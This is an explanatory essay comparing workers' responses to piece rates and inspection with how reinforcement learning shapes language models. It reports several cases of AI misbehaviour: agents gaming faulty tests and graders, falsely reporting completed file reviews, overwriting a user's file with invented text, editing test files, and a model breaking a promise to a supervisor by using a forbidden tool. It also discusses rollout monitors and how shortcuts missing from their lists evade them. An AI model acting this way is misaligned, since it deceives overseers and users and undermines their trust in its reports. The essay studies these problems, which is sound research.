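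All the recorded attempts at this task earned the full reward, so none had an advantage over the others. The update would therefore have favoured neither accurate nor false reports, leaving both about as probable as before. The false claim would become more common only if it tended to appear in successful attempts when others failed, or if something else in training reinforced it.

An AI agent wrote the scoring program in this case, after researchers asked it to design training tasks without the safeguards that *EnvOpt* proposes. The same set-up produced another task in which a model earned a fifth of the reward for doing nothing, because a document that counted towards the score already existed when the task began.

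Models trained on the unaided agent's tasks scored 1.2 to 7 points lower on average than before training, depending on the model. In one recorded test, a user asked to see a file. An earlier version of the model left the file unchanged, but a later version overwrote it with invented text. The tasks had other problems besides faulty scoring, so the whole decline can't be blamed on scoring. Still, the result shows that a model can get worse while training on tasks it appears to complete.

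### Why a guess is worth more than an admission

Rewards that credit right answers but don't penalize wrong ones have a related weakness. Suppose a question has five plausible answers and the model doesn't know which is correct. In a group of eight attempts, it guesses five times and replies "I don't know" three times. One guess happens to be right and earns 1, while the four wrong guesses and the three "I don't know" replies all earn 0.

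The average reward is 0.125, so the lucky guess has an advantage of 0.875 and each of the other seven attempts has −0.125. The advantages of the five guesses sum to 0.375 and those of the three admissions to −0.375, so the update makes guessing more probable overall and "I don't know" less probable. If none of the guesses is right, every reward is the same and nothing changes. Under this reward, the advantage of admitting ignorance is therefore never positive.

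Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this kind of scoring leads language models to guess when they should admit uncertainty. Zhang treats leaky tests as a special case of the same weakness, since a program that passes scores 1 whether or not it is correct.

The same arithmetic can apply to the file reviews. If a grader gives 1 to a report that claims to be complete and 0 to one that admits a gap, an agent that has skipped files scores higher by claiming it read them all, unless the grader checks. Nobody has shown that the models in OverclaimBench learned their behavior this way, but a developer who scored long tasks by their final messages would create this incentive.

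A model also loses less by guessing than a pieceworker usually does. If a firm refuses a box, the packer has lost time she could have spent filling another. A model in training has a fixed number of attempts at each question, so a wrong guess uses up one attempt, just as an honest "I don't know" would.

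## What inspection changes for workers and for models

A model loses very little reward for a wrong guess, and a packer loses no pay for a badly wrapped jar if nobody opens the box. Inspection can change this if its result affects the reward or the pay. In *The Consequences of a Piece Rate on Quantity and Quality*, John Heywood, Stanley Siebert and Xiangdong Wei tested how workers respond to inspection by checking one group of data-entry workers five times as often as another.

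### Typists at two inspection rates

The workers were students on a four-week internship in Shenzhen, China. They were hired and assigned to the morning or afternoon shift by lottery. Their job was to type in questionnaires from a real survey, and 59 of them finished the internship. Another firm had already entered the same questionnaires and checked them twice, so a computer could count every mistake, including those no manager had looked for.

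Each student earned 50 yuan a day for the first seven working days after training, then 1.2 yuan per questionnaire for the next ten. Under both schemes, managers checked a random 50% of the morning shift and 10% of the afternoon shift each day. A student caught making mistakes on the daily wage was reprimanded but lost no pay. On the piece rate, a student who was checked lost 1.5% of the day's pay for each percentage point of errors.

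| Students checked each day | Errors, daily wage | Errors, piece rate | Words a day, daily wage | Words a day, piece rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.54% | 3.69% | 14,200 | 15,900 |
| 50% | 3.54% | 3.37% | 11,300 | 12,200 |

Under the piece rate, errors rose in the lightly checked group and fell in the closely checked one. The 0.32 percentage point gap that opened between them is statistically significant, but the evidence for each group's change alone is weaker. Under the daily wage, the closely checked students typed about a fifth less than the lightly checked ones and were no more accurate. Heywood and colleagues suggest that checking people discourages them when no money is at stake.

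Drawing lots made the two groups comparable, but one group always worked in the morning and the other always in the afternoon. The difference in output under the daily wage could therefore be partly due to the shift. The changes within each shift are better evidence, because a constant difference between mornings and afternoons cancels out. All the students also worked under the piece rate second, when they had more practice. Practice may explain some of the extra output, but it doesn't readily explain why errors rose in one group and fell in the other.

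The fines were small compared with the pay. A student who entered 50 questionnaires with a 4% error rate earned 60 yuan and lost 3.60 if the managers checked her work. Her expected fine was 0.36 yuan in the lightly checked group and 1.80 in the closely checked one. Cutting her error rate to 3% would have saved her an average of 0.09 yuan in the first group and 0.45 in the second, while entering one more questionnaire would have earned her 1.20.

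The effect is a little surprising because the sums were so small. The students didn't know that the groups had different inspection rates, so they had to judge the risk from how often managers checked them and their colleagues. Perhaps they disliked being fined more than the amounts would suggest, or worried about the internship certificate that counted towards their degree. But they could have worried about the certificate under the daily wage too, when closer checking made no difference to accuracy.

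Other studies the paper cites found similar effects. In a call centre that collected donations, workers cheated less when the firm monitored them more closely. In Malawi, monitoring improved the quality of day labourers' work but reduced the quantity.

Commitment mattered as well as inspection, since students who found the work meaningful typed more and made fewer mistakes. Heywood and colleagues estimate that the most committed students, on a daily wage with light checking, would do about as well as the least committed on a piece rate with close checking. A firm can therefore hire more carefully instead of checking more often, if that is cheaper.

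### How large a penalty the packer needs

In the two-effort example, a piece rate of 3 with k = 0.5 raised the packer's quantity effort from 10 to 14 and lowered her quality effort from 10 to 8. To see how inspection and penalties work together, suppose that each extra unit of quality effort prevents one defect. If the firm inspects a share m of the work and deducts f for each defect it finds, each defect costs the packer m × f on average.

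As before, x and y are the changes in quantity and quality effort from their levels on a fixed wage. Her best choice now satisfies

x + 0.5y = 3 and y + 0.5x = m × f.

For quality effort to return to 10, y must be zero. The first equation then gives x = 3, and the second gives m × f = 1.5. The penalty must be 15 at a 10% inspection rate, or 3 at 50%. Quantity effort is 13 in both cases, well above the fixed-wage level.

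If the firm keeps the penalty at 3 and changes only the inspection rate, the results are

| Inspection rate | Quantity effort | Quality effort |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 14 | 8 |
| 10% | 13.8 | 8.4 |
| 50% | 13 | 10 |
| 100% | 12 | 12 |

This resembles the typing experiment, where the closely checked students became more accurate and increased their output less than the others did. We can compare only the direction of the results, because nobody measured the students' effort or their value of k.

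The firm can inspect less often if it raises the penalty, because the packer cares only about the inspection rate multiplied by the penalty. In practice, though, few workers would accept a penalty of 15, five times what the packer earns from a unit of quantity effort, for one defect, especially if the inspector might be wrong. A cautious worker would also respond more strongly to a rare, heavy fine than to a frequent, light one with the same average, and would want higher pay for taking the risk.

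The worker may respond before the firm inspects anything. If the firm announces on Friday that supervisors will open half the boxes from Monday, she can start wrapping properly on Monday morning. Inspection affects her choice only through the rate she expects, although announcements will presumably stop working if the firm doesn't follow through.

### The same inspection in training

In the three-output example, the policy starts with a 5% chance of producing a sound solution, a 20% chance of taking a shortcut and a 75% chance of failing. Suppose the developer inspects a random 10% of rollouts. Assume, generously, that the developer recognises every shortcut in that sample and never mistakes a sound solution for one.

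If catching a shortcut only cancels its reward, shortcuts still earn 0.9 on average. The average reward over all outputs is 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.23, and with a step size of 1, the changes in log-weight are

- sound solution: 0.05 × (1 − 0.23) = 0.0385
- shortcut: 0.20 × (0.9 − 0.23) = 0.134

The shortcut's log-weight therefore rises about 3.5 times as fast as the sound solution's, compared with four times as fast without inspection. After 12 steps, the shortcut's probability is 86%, compared with 88% without inspection. Even with half the rollouts inspected, its log-weight initially rises about 1.6 times as fast as the sound solution's.

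Because a shortcut now earns less on average than a sound solution, the sound solution eventually prevails, as the theory of Rad and colleagues predicts. But in the example it needs more than a hundred further steps to overtake the shortcut, and a real training run may give a model only a few attempts at each task.

The developer can speed this up by giving a caught shortcut a negative reward. Let s be the average reward for a shortcut, including the times when the inspection catches it. Its log-weight stops rising at the first step if s equals the overall average, so

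s = 0.05 + 0.2s, which gives s = 0.0625.

At 10% inspection, nine shortcuts in ten still earn a reward of 1, so the reward for a caught one must be about −8.4. At 50% inspection, a reward of −0.9 is enough. Even with these penalties, the shortcut's probability rises slowly for a while because failures are becoming rarer. It falls once sound solutions have raised the average reward.

The packer can respond to an announced inspection rate, but the update uses only the rewards of sampled rollouts. At 10% inspection, a group of eight attempts has about a 15% chance of including a caught shortcut. In the other 85% of groups, the update is the same as it would be without inspection and reinforces any shortcuts that passed. The penalty has to be large to offset those updates.

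A large penalty has side effects. Suppose one group contains a caught shortcut, an uncaught shortcut, a sound solution and five failures. If the caught shortcut receives a reward of −8.4, the group's average reward is −0.8. The uncaught shortcut and the sound solution each have an advantage of 1.8, and each failure has an advantage of 0.8. Because the penalty pulls the average below the failures' reward, the update reinforces five patches that don't work.

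GRPO further limits the effect of large penalties by dividing by the standard deviation, which grows with the penalty. In a group of eight, no penalty can push an advantage below about −2.6. With the starting probabilities and 10% inspection, the shortcut's average advantage stays positive however severe the penalty is. At 50% inspection, a severe enough penalty makes it negative. A developer using GRPO therefore can't always make up for rare inspection with a heavier penalty, whereas the firm in theory can.

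Egashira and colleagues ran the closest experiment to this with real models, using the arithmetic tasks and deliberately faulty checkers described earlier. At regular intervals, they replaced the faulty checker with an accurate one for a whole training step. Where the fault had only held accuracy below its normal level, using the accurate checker every ten steps was mostly enough to repair the damage, although learning was slower. Where the fault had made accuracy collapse, the same schedule only delayed the collapse slightly, but using the accurate checker every second step prevented it.

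In most cases, the models kept the habit that the faulty checker rewarded but learned to combine it with correct answers. The faulty checker then accepted everything and no longer favoured one answer over another, so the models learned mainly from the steps with the accurate checker. That was good enough for arithmetic, where the habit did no harm once the answers were right. It would be less reassuring if the habit were itself something the developer wanted to prevent, such as false reporting.

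### Better tests and better tasks

Since a program can already test every patch, most current repairs try to improve what the checks recognise.

Writing many more tests hardly improved the trained model in Zhang's experiment. Repairing only the worst test suites can take less work. According to *Checking the Checkers*, sampling 16 programs per task before training let Zhang predict where the tests would reward wrong code. Repairing the 18 worst suites removed about half of the false positives.

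The same review describes an automated procedure that repaired 9 of 11 exploitable coding tasks for a total of $3.60. But the new tests needed checking too. When language models wrote tests to close such gaps, 61.9% of the tests wrongly rejected the known correct patch. A developer who added them without running them would have replaced false positives with rejections of correct work.

More accurate checkers can also help less than expected. *Checking the Checkers* cites a checker of mathematical answers that was far more accurate than a standard one but improved the trained model by only 0.8 points. Another system, which used a language model after a rule-based check, gained 2.3 points and took 25.7% more training time.

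Another fix is to remove tasks that cannot be scored fairly. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team had a language model examine each software task before training. The model read the files and tests, ran commands, and checked whether the instructions were clear and the tests matched them. The most thorough version of this check averaged about 27 turns per task.

The judge was good at recognising clear instructions but less reliable at judging whether the tests matched them. Its best version had an F1 score of 81 out of 100 on test matching, measured against human labels. F1 combines the share of relevant cases a judge finds with the share of its findings that are right. Filtering tasks this way improved the trained model on two of three software benchmarks and made little difference on the third.

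The judge also found that tasks no attempt had solved were much more likely to be faulty than tasks the model solved often. Without this finding, a developer might assume the unsolved tasks were just difficult and run more attempts on them. Extra attempts can mainly produce more shortcuts, as in the earlier example of a hard task.

### Watching how the model works

Even a good test of the finished patch can't show whether the agent copied the real repair from the internet. The Qwen Team removed later changes from each project's history and cut off network access where a task didn't need it, but the agent still retrieved an existing solution in about 4% of the rollouts the team examined. Those rollouts passed the tests 72% of the time, compared with 60% overall.

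The team therefore added a monitor that read the record of every rollout during training, including the commands, the files opened and any network access. When the record matched a known shortcut, such as searching for the original repair, the training software reduced the reward. After each stretch of training, a language model also reviewed a sample of rollouts for new shortcuts, and the team added any recurring ones to the monitor's list.

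The monitor, like a test program, checks every rollout but detects only the shortcuts on its list. Like the packer's supervisor, the reviewer can notice something new but sees only a sample.

*The Verification Horizon* compares models trained with and without the monitor, averaged over three software benchmarks:

| Result | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests, no shortcut detected | 40.22% | 60.53% |
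| Passed the tests, shortcut detected | 28.57% | 0.56% |

The overall pass rate, which is the sum of the two rows, fell from about 69% to 61%. A developer who looked only at test results would have concluded that the monitor made the model worse.

The improvement is large, but the evaluation used the same monitor to identify shortcuts. The 0.56% therefore covers only shortcuts the monitor could recognise, and any others would appear in the first row. Penalising only the shortcuts it catches can favour the ones it misses. The sampled reviews reduce this risk if the reviewer can recognise new shortcuts.

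The monitor also requires someone to keep paying for the reviews and updating the list, because a more capable model may find shortcuts that earlier versions never produced. The Qwen Team argues more broadly that "no fixed reward function can remain effective" as models improve. Its experiments support this for several rewards it tried, but can't establish it for every possible reward.

### Rewarding good tests

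A model can also learn to check its own work more carefully. In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a coding agent to write both a patch and a test for it. An agent can easily approve its own patch by writing a weak test, so part of the reward depended on whether the test could detect patches known to be wrong.

Some of the wrong patches came from the agent's other attempts at the same bug. The training software made others by adding faults to the agent's own patch, such as a changed boundary value or a reversed condition. A trusted set of tests, hidden from the agent, confirmed that each patch was wrong. The agent then earned credit for the wrong patches its test detected.

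The median number of assertions (statements that a particular result must hold) per test rose from 0 to 11 during this stage of training. In a fixed collection of patches, 30% of the wrong ones passed the original model's tests, compared with 12.6% for the trained model's tests.

The experiment also included a version that rewarded only correct patches. It is one of the few direct measurements of what happens to a quality that the reward ignores:

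| Training reward | Bugs fixed on the first attempt | Accepted patches that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 35.2% | 26.8% |
| Correct patches only | 39.6% | 28.5% |
| Correct patches and good tests | 43.0% | 41.7% |

Rewarding only correct patches barely changed the quality of the tests and didn't make them worse. Under the multitask model, one might have expected worse tests if patches and tests competed for effort. Rewarding good tests improved the patches as well, so the two kinds of work seem to have helped each other.

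Mohsin and colleagues had to prevent some new shortcuts. A test could appear to detect every wrong patch by crashing, so crashes earned no credit. When they removed this rule, the share of bugs fixed on the first attempt fell from 43.0% to 39.6%. They also set the weights so that any correct patch earned more in total than any incorrect one, however good the accompanying test was.

The method still depends on trusted tests to identify the wrong patches used in training. The trained model's tests rejected 91% of patches with the kinds of artificial fault used in training, but only 74% of wrong patches that other models had produced naturally. They also rejected 22% of correct alternative repairs. In a smaller experiment, penalising these false rejections reduced the rate to 16%.

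### New measures, new shortcuts

Each new measure gives the model another target, and there may be an easy way to meet it. In *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) rewarded code in which an automatic analyser found no security or maintenance problems. This is the earlier example in which the model learned to write empty programs.

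The repaired reward averages the quality score with the share of functional tests passed, and gives −1 to code that won't run. A secure, working program can now earn 1. But if an empty program counts as running, it can still earn 0.5 for having no flaws, the same as a program that passes every test but has a security hole. The empty program no longer ranks first, but the reward doesn't distinguish between these two failures.

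*PurpCode* (2025), a project to train models to write secure code, met a similar problem. Its models learned that a response without code is always secure. The developers still wanted them to refuse malicious requests, so they gave refusals a reward of 0.8, while secure code received the full reward and insecure code received none. On a legitimate task, a model that would write secure code less than 80% of the time would therefore still get a higher average reward by refusing.

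Formal proofs don't remove the problem either. In *SpecRL* (2026), a model wrote specifications, which are precise statements of what a program must do, and software checked whether the program satisfied them. A specification that requires nothing is always satisfied, so it could score higher than a serious attempt that failed the check. The developers gave these empty specifications a reward of zero.

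These shortcuts were fairly easy to spot because the outputs were empty, but others look more like real work. In *The Verification Horizon*, models being trained to build web pages wrote longer and longer code when the judge saw only the code and still images of the page. A judge that clicked buttons and filled in forms gave better results without the growth in length, but it required running each page in a browser and recording what happened.

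Gains on a new measure therefore need checking against something the measure doesn't include. Kadam compared ways of improving code against generating several programs and keeping the best, using the same number of model calls. Repeatedly revising code in response to an automatic analyser reduced the number of problems the analyser reported, but a separate judge rated the revised code lower for every model in the comparison.

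## Whether a model responds to its reward or is shaped by it

When a developer adds a measure to the reward, the trained model usually does better on that measure and may do worse on something else. The packer responds to piece rates by moving effort to the work that earns pay. It is less clear whether a model moves its effort toward what is rewarded, and the answer affects which findings about pieceworkers apply to training.

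### Behaving as if effort were limited

Wang and Huang apply the multitask model to AI systems without claiming that a system weighs anything up. They argue that the model only has to fit the behaviour, which must look as if the system had divided a limited amount of effort among several qualities. Economists have often defended their models of people in the same way.

Let w be the value the developer places on a quality and r the weight the reward gives it. A number λ, between 0 and 1, stands for how far the reward drives the system's behaviour, as opposed to the developer's own aims, which the system may partly have absorbed. Wang and Huang then define a distortion index, which is the weight a quality receives in the system's behaviour divided by its value to the developer:

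- measured quality: λr/w + (1 − λ)
- unmeasured quality: 1 − λ

Suppose a developer values a program's correctness and readability equally, but the tests measure only correctness. If w and r are 1 and λ is 0.5, the index is 1 for correctness and 0.5 for readability. Suppose also that each quality equals the square root of the effort put into it, and that total effort is 100. The developer would prefer a 50-50 split, which gives a total value of 14.14.

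The system behaves as if it were maximising √e1 + 0.5√e2, where e1 is effort on correctness and e2 is effort on readability. At the maximum, one more unit of effort adds the same amount whether it goes to correctness or readability, so e2 is a quarter of e1. The split is 80 to 20 and the total value is 13.42, a loss of about 5%. If λ is 0.9, the split is 99 to 1 and the loss is about 23%.

Developers could in principle work out much of this before releasing a system. When a neural network does the scoring, they can calculate how much the score changes with each quality, and they can ask users or experts what each quality is worth. A firm can't do the same with a supervisor's opinion. Wang and Huang give flattery as an example. If raters can't tell an uncomfortable truth from a pleasant mistake, the reward gives too much weight to pleasing the user, and the index predicts that the system will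 flatter.

The number λ is harder to measure. Wang and Huang propose comparing the system's behaviour with and without evaluation. That works for the packer, who may wrap more jars when the supervisor is in the room, but it misses habits that evaluation has already formed. The *CoastRunners* boat, for example, would presumably keep circling its lagoon if someone switched off the score. The comparison would then put λ at zero, which implies no distortion, even though the reward had produced all of the boat's odd behaviour.

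### Is the loss inevitable?

Wang and Huang conclude that reward hacking is a "structural equilibrium, not a correctable bug". They prove that if the evaluation leaves out some quality and λ is above zero, the system puts less effort into the unmeasured qualities than the developer would like, or at best the same amount. The proof assumes that total effort is fixed, which they justify on the grounds that all computation is finite.

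However, a limit affects behaviour only if the system reaches it. If a coding agent could have used 100,000 tokens but submitted its patch after 3,000, it did not skip a security check for lack of room. Lack of room also can't explain why agents skipped files in Smyth and colleagues' reviews, although a habit of brevity from earlier training might.

The total can also grow. Suppose training makes the system so much more capable that it has the equivalent of 250 units of effort instead of 100. At a split of 80 to 20, readability now gets 50 units, as much as the developer originally wanted. The theorem compares the system's split with the best split of the same total, not with the system before training, so it can hold even if every quality improves. It is therefore consistent with Kadam's finding that more capable models write more secure code, and it gives no particular reason to expect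 code to get worse.

The proof also assumes that effort on one quality does nothing for another. Wang and Huang say that a connection between qualities would reduce the loss but not remove it, as long as the connection is imperfect. That seems too strong. If half of any effort on correctness in the example also counted towards readability, the developer's best split would be 100 to 0, because work on correctness would improve both. The system would also choose 100 to 0, so nothing would be lost. A bricklayer is in a similar position if laying one course level helps him lay the next one faster.

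Wang and Huang also predict that the problem will get worse as developers give agents more tools, because each pair of tools can interact in ways that need checking. With 10 tools, there are 10 single uses and 45 pairs to check, or 55 in total. With 20 tools, there are 210. A developer who builds five checks per tool would cover 50 of the 55 but only 100 of the 210. They suggest a useful experiment, which is to give the same model more tools and measure the qualities that the evaluations leave out.

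The counting is less convincing for a single overall score, which they treat as covering just one quality. The packer's pay is also one number, and the firm could base it on boxes, wrapping and breakages together. In their own model, a single score that gives every quality its proper weight leads to the ideal split. Such a score is very hard to build, but the difficulty lies in what it takes into account and has little to do with how many figures the system receives.

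An earlier proof, in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021), shows more explicitly how bad neglect can get. In the paper's example, a robot rearranges a world with limited resources. A person values several features of this world, but the robot's reward includes only some of them. If the robot raises its score as far as it can, every feature left out of the reward ends up at its lowest possible level, because the robot can always raise its score by using the resources that feature took up.

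Whether this is a disaster depends on how low that level is. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the person's losses can become as large as you like if pushing any feature up without limit eventually makes the person worse off overall, and if the neglected features can fall far enough. In the readability example, neither quality can go below zero, so the loss can never exceed 29%. The loss from leaving a jar unwrapped is limited too, but an agent that can delete a customer's database can do far more damage. The proof also assumes that the robot optimises to the end, whereas developers stop training at some point, often while the overall outcome is still improving.

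### A contract that only one side has read

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) had already compared rewards with contracts in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*. They point out that contracts between people nearly always have gaps. A promise to deliver a hundred pounds of peas on Tuesday for $200 doesn't cover hurricanes or rotten peas. Drafters can't think of everything, and some of what they do think of is too expensive to write down or impossible to verify. Reward designers leave gaps for much the same reasons. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that a badly specified reward is "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

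Human contracts work despite their gaps because people share an understanding of what the contracts leave out. If the firm's agreement with the packer doesn't mention paper, she still knows that people who pack glass are supposed to wrap it, and a court or an angry colleague might agree. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want AI systems that can fill gaps with the same kind of background knowledge. Language models have since learned a lot of it from human writing, but they aren't rewarded for using it if the reward doesn't depend on whether the glass is wrapped.

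They also describe a "seemingly critical difference" between human agents and AI systems. A human agent has her own interests, so the firm has to give her a reason to serve its interests. An AI system gets its goal from the designer, so at first sight it has no separate interests for an incentive to overcome. People also leave gaps in contracts on purpose, for example to hide what they know while bargaining. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield say that this applies less easily to AI, since nobody thinks of a machine as bargaining over its reward.

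They nevertheless argue that a conflict of interest appears as soon as the stated reward differs from what people value. Each side then tries to do well by its own standard, and they call such systems "weakly strategic". This argument assumes that the system is trying to do well by its stated reward.

### Reward as the cause of a habit

Turner (2022) rejects that assumption in *Reward is not the optimization target*, arguing that a reward is an event in training that strengthens whatever produced the rewarded behaviour, rather than an instruction or an offer. Turner writes that "reward chisels cognitive grooves into an agent", and argues that the trained system may never pursue reward at all.

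Turner considers a robot that learns to tidy up. Whenever it puts rubbish in the bin, a person presses a button, and the training software strengthens whatever led the robot to do so, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. Later the robot learns how the button works. Turner asks why it would want to press the button itself. It has never been rewarded for pressing the button, and all the habits it learned in training are about rubbish.

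Training that selects for high reward does not necessarily produce a model that wants high reward, because it selects just as strongly for anything else that always goes along with reward. If the robot earns reward only in a blue room, one could just as reasonably predict that it will come to care about blue walls. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but most people want food, company and sex much more than they want as many descendants as possible.

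Textbook proofs that a learner will find the policy with the highest reward don't settle the question either, because they assume that the learner tries every action often enough. Turner observes that a real system that tried every possible action would soon destroy itself, and that a person doesn't have to become a drug addict just because drugs would be rewarding.

Turner's argument applies to policy-gradient methods, which include GRPO. It concerns what a trained system pursues, so it doesn't conflict with the evidence on shortcuts. If a model returns the expected answer instead of fixing the bug, training may simply have strengthened that behavior. Turner reserves the term "reward optimizer" for a system that reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward.

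Wang and Huang could accept all of this, since they only need the system to behave as if it were dividing its effort. A habit and a decision can produce the same 80 to 20 split, but they lead to different behaviour when conditions change.

### What a packer can do that training can't

The packer can foresee a shortcut that nobody has tried. Before she packs any boxes, she can read that the firm pays fifty cents per sealed box and work out that using less paper won't reduce her pay. Training, however, gets information only from outputs the model has produced. If a shortcut has a one in a million chance on each attempt, a run of 6,400 attempts, the size of Zhang's, has less than a 1% chance of including it. If the chance is one in a thousand, the run will almost certainly include it.

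According to EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, models in many different training set-ups learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for hacks. In one run, a measure of hacking rose about five times more slowly than the reward.

The claim that training reinforces only what the model has tried needs two qualifications. First, an update that strengthens one output also strengthens similar ones, including some the model has never produced. Second, a language model writes out a lot of reasoning before it acts. If it works out during an attempt that the tests ignore some requirement, it can use a shortcut that appears in none of its earlier attempts. This is a kind of foresight, and training can then reinforce both the shortcut and the reasoning that led to it.

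Researchers disagree about how far training can take a model beyond what it could already do. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes one group who think that reinforcement learning only makes a model more reliable at producing answers it could already produce. They point out that the original model, given enough attempts at each problem, solves at least as many problems as the trained one. Others reply that long training on unfamiliar tasks can lead to new solutions. If the first group is right, developers could find most future shortcuts in advance by sampling heavily from the original model. In Zhang's experiment, most of the persistent errors were indeed there from the start.

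The packer also reacts to news about pay. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) tested whether AI agents do something similar by describing incentives in their prompts. Over 240 runs, with two models and 60 tasks, this had no detectable effect on the agents' success rate (p = 0.62). Giving agents more resources, such as a stronger model or more time to think, raised success on the hardest kind of task from 60% to 100%, but that is like giving the packer a better machine. The experiment was small, and an agent already doing its best has little room to respond to a promised reward. It also measured only task success, not the qualities that a promised reward might lead an agent to neglect.

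A firm that raises its piece rate pays more for speed, and the multitask model predicts that the packer will respond. Under GRPO, doubling every reward or adding the same amount to each has no effect, because both changes cancel out when the software calculates the advantages. Training depends on how the attempts at a task compare with one another, so it has no equivalent of a generous flat wage.

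Finally, the packer can resent the scheme, ask for more money or find another job, so the firm has to set terms that keep the job worth her while. The training rule has no such limit, because nothing in the calculation corresponds to a model turning down the terms. This makes some schemes easier to impose on a model, but it also deprives the developer of the warning that the firm might have got from the packer's complaints about a bad scheme.

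### When a model learns about its grader

Several people objected to Turner's essay as soon as it appeared. Paul Christiano argued in a comment that a system which understands the world well can get more reward by choosing whatever it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task, so training would tend to find policies that do this. Steve Byrnes replied that a system may come to care about the task first, while completing it is still what gets rewarded, and may then avoid the experiences that would change this. Lukas Finnveden thought this plausible if reward and task diverge only in rare and extreme cases. But when people rate the answers, a system can almost always do slightly better by working out what the raters will like.

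The advantage of aiming at the reward therefore depends largely on how often the reward and the task disagree. If they agree on 98 tasks in 100, a policy that aims at the reward can earn at most two points more than one that does every task perfectly. It loses that advantage if reasoning about the reward causes more than two extra mistakes per hundred tasks. A policy can gain far more by aiming at the reward when the tests are easy to game or the rater is easily flattered.

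A training rule that only strengthens certain outputs can also produce a policy that responds to reward without further training, much as a person would. Suppose a small network has to press one of two levers, and only the left one gives a reward. A network without a memory learns to press left, and if the reward moves to the right lever, it keeps pressing left until further training changes it. Now suppose the network has a record of its recent presses and their rewards, and the reward often moves between the levers during training. The network can then learn the best policy, which is to switch levers after a few presses without reward. If it does, it will keep switching this way after training has ended and its weights no longer change.

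That network can see its rewards. A coding model usually can't, though it can run tests and read their output. Its pretraining text also covers tests, graders and reinforcement learning, so unlike Turner's tidying robot, it may start reinforcement learning with thoughts about reward that training could strengthen. Turner acknowledged in the essay that starting from a language model changes the situation in ways still to be analysed.

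In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (OpenAI, 2026), Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya looked for such thoughts in the written reasoning of o3, an OpenAI model from 2025. They examined versions saved during training that aimed only at capability, before any safety training. Reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor the model became more common as training went on. In one test, it increased steadily while the total length of the reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase.

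It also began searching its environment for a grading program more often. But successful reward hacking stayed very rare in the training tasks during this period. Training can apparently make a model reason more about graders even when it rarely hacks its reward.

A model's writing about graders may not explain its behavior, though. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, by Axel Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested this by changing what models believed. The researchers fine-tuned two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy read that the grader rewards one style of code while users prefer another, and the other copy read the reverse. The documents never described how AI models behave, so the copies had no behavior to imitate. If each copy used the style it had read the grader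 rewards more than the other copy did, the model was following the grader.

Over four saved versions of o3, the model's tendency to side with the grader grew on average across 14 coding tests. The trend was strong on some tests and unclear on others. The results changed much less when the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership, with no grader involved.

The most striking result comes from a task in which the model promises a supervisor that it won't use a certain editing tool, and then finds that it needs the tool to finish. One copy had read that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other had read the opposite. The table gives the share of runs in which each copy broke its promise:

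| Version of o3 | Grader said to reward finishing | Grader said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version already broke its promise about as often before it had read any of the documents, so the documents didn't teach it to. Reading that the grader rewards honesty changed its behaviour, even though nobody had rewarded it for keeping a promise in the meantime. This is very close to the case of the packer who starts wrapping on Monday because of what she heard on Friday.

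Højmark and colleagues' result does not necessarily contradict Su's, because the experiments differed in two ways. Su put the incentive in the prompt, which Højmark and colleagues avoided because a model might disbelieve such a statement or treat it as a test. They also gave the model a conflict to resolve, while Su's agents mostly had to do their best.

Learning to cheat seems to strengthen the tendency. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models on coding tasks until they learned to edit the test files. The difference in coding style between the two copies rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in the grader's favour for one model, and from 2 to 15 for the other. The documents never mentioned test files, so the models had learned something broader than how to edit them.

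The evidence on o3 comes from a single training run, and Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents many times before the method worked reliably. The evidence also doesn't show that the model values reward for its own sake, since a model with some other aim might please the grader to achieve it. For the comparison with piecework, the model's motive matters less than the fact that it responds to the grader. Turner was right that reward need not become something a model pursues, but some models do take account of what they think the grader wants, and training can strengthen this tendency.

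### Selection without anyone deciding

Quality can also fall without any worker changing how she works. Suppose a careful packer fills 10 boxes an hour and a hasty one fills 14. They earn the same at $6 an hour, but at $0.50 a box the careful packer earns $5 an hour and the hasty one $7. If careful packers then leave for other jobs and hasty ones apply, the quality of the firm's packing falls. This kind of sorting, which Jack didn't find in Malawi, still depends on workers who know the rate and compare it with pay in other jobs.

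*The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (2016), by Paul Smaldino and Richard McElreath, describes a computer model in which research quality declines without any scientist cheating or deciding to take less trouble. Laboratories that publish more are more likely to have their methods copied and to train students who start laboratories of their own. Careful work takes longer, so careful laboratories publish less. Over time, methods get worse and more of the published findings are false. Attempts to replicate findings slow the decline but don't stop it.

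Suppose half the laboratories are careful and publish 10 papers a year, while the other half are hasty and publish 14. If each kind produces new laboratories in proportion to its papers, the share of careful laboratories falls from 50% to about 42% in one generation and to about 16% after five.

Training a model is more like this than like a conversation about pay. The policy produces many outputs, and the software makes the successful ones more common. In Barzdukas and colleagues' model with two characters, for example, training raised the share of the character that answered the rewarded questions. Developers also select among finished models. If a company trains five versions and releases the one that passes the most tests, it may pick the version that is best at exploiting them, even if it never used the test results in training.

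Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* applies the idea to motives, using what it calls the behavioural selection model. A motive gains influence over a model's behaviour if it leads to actions that cause training to strengthen that motive. Several quite different motives would do about equally well. A model might want reward, or something closely tied to it. It might want something in the distant future and do well in training to help bring it about. Or it might have a patchwork of narrow habits that together earn a high reward.

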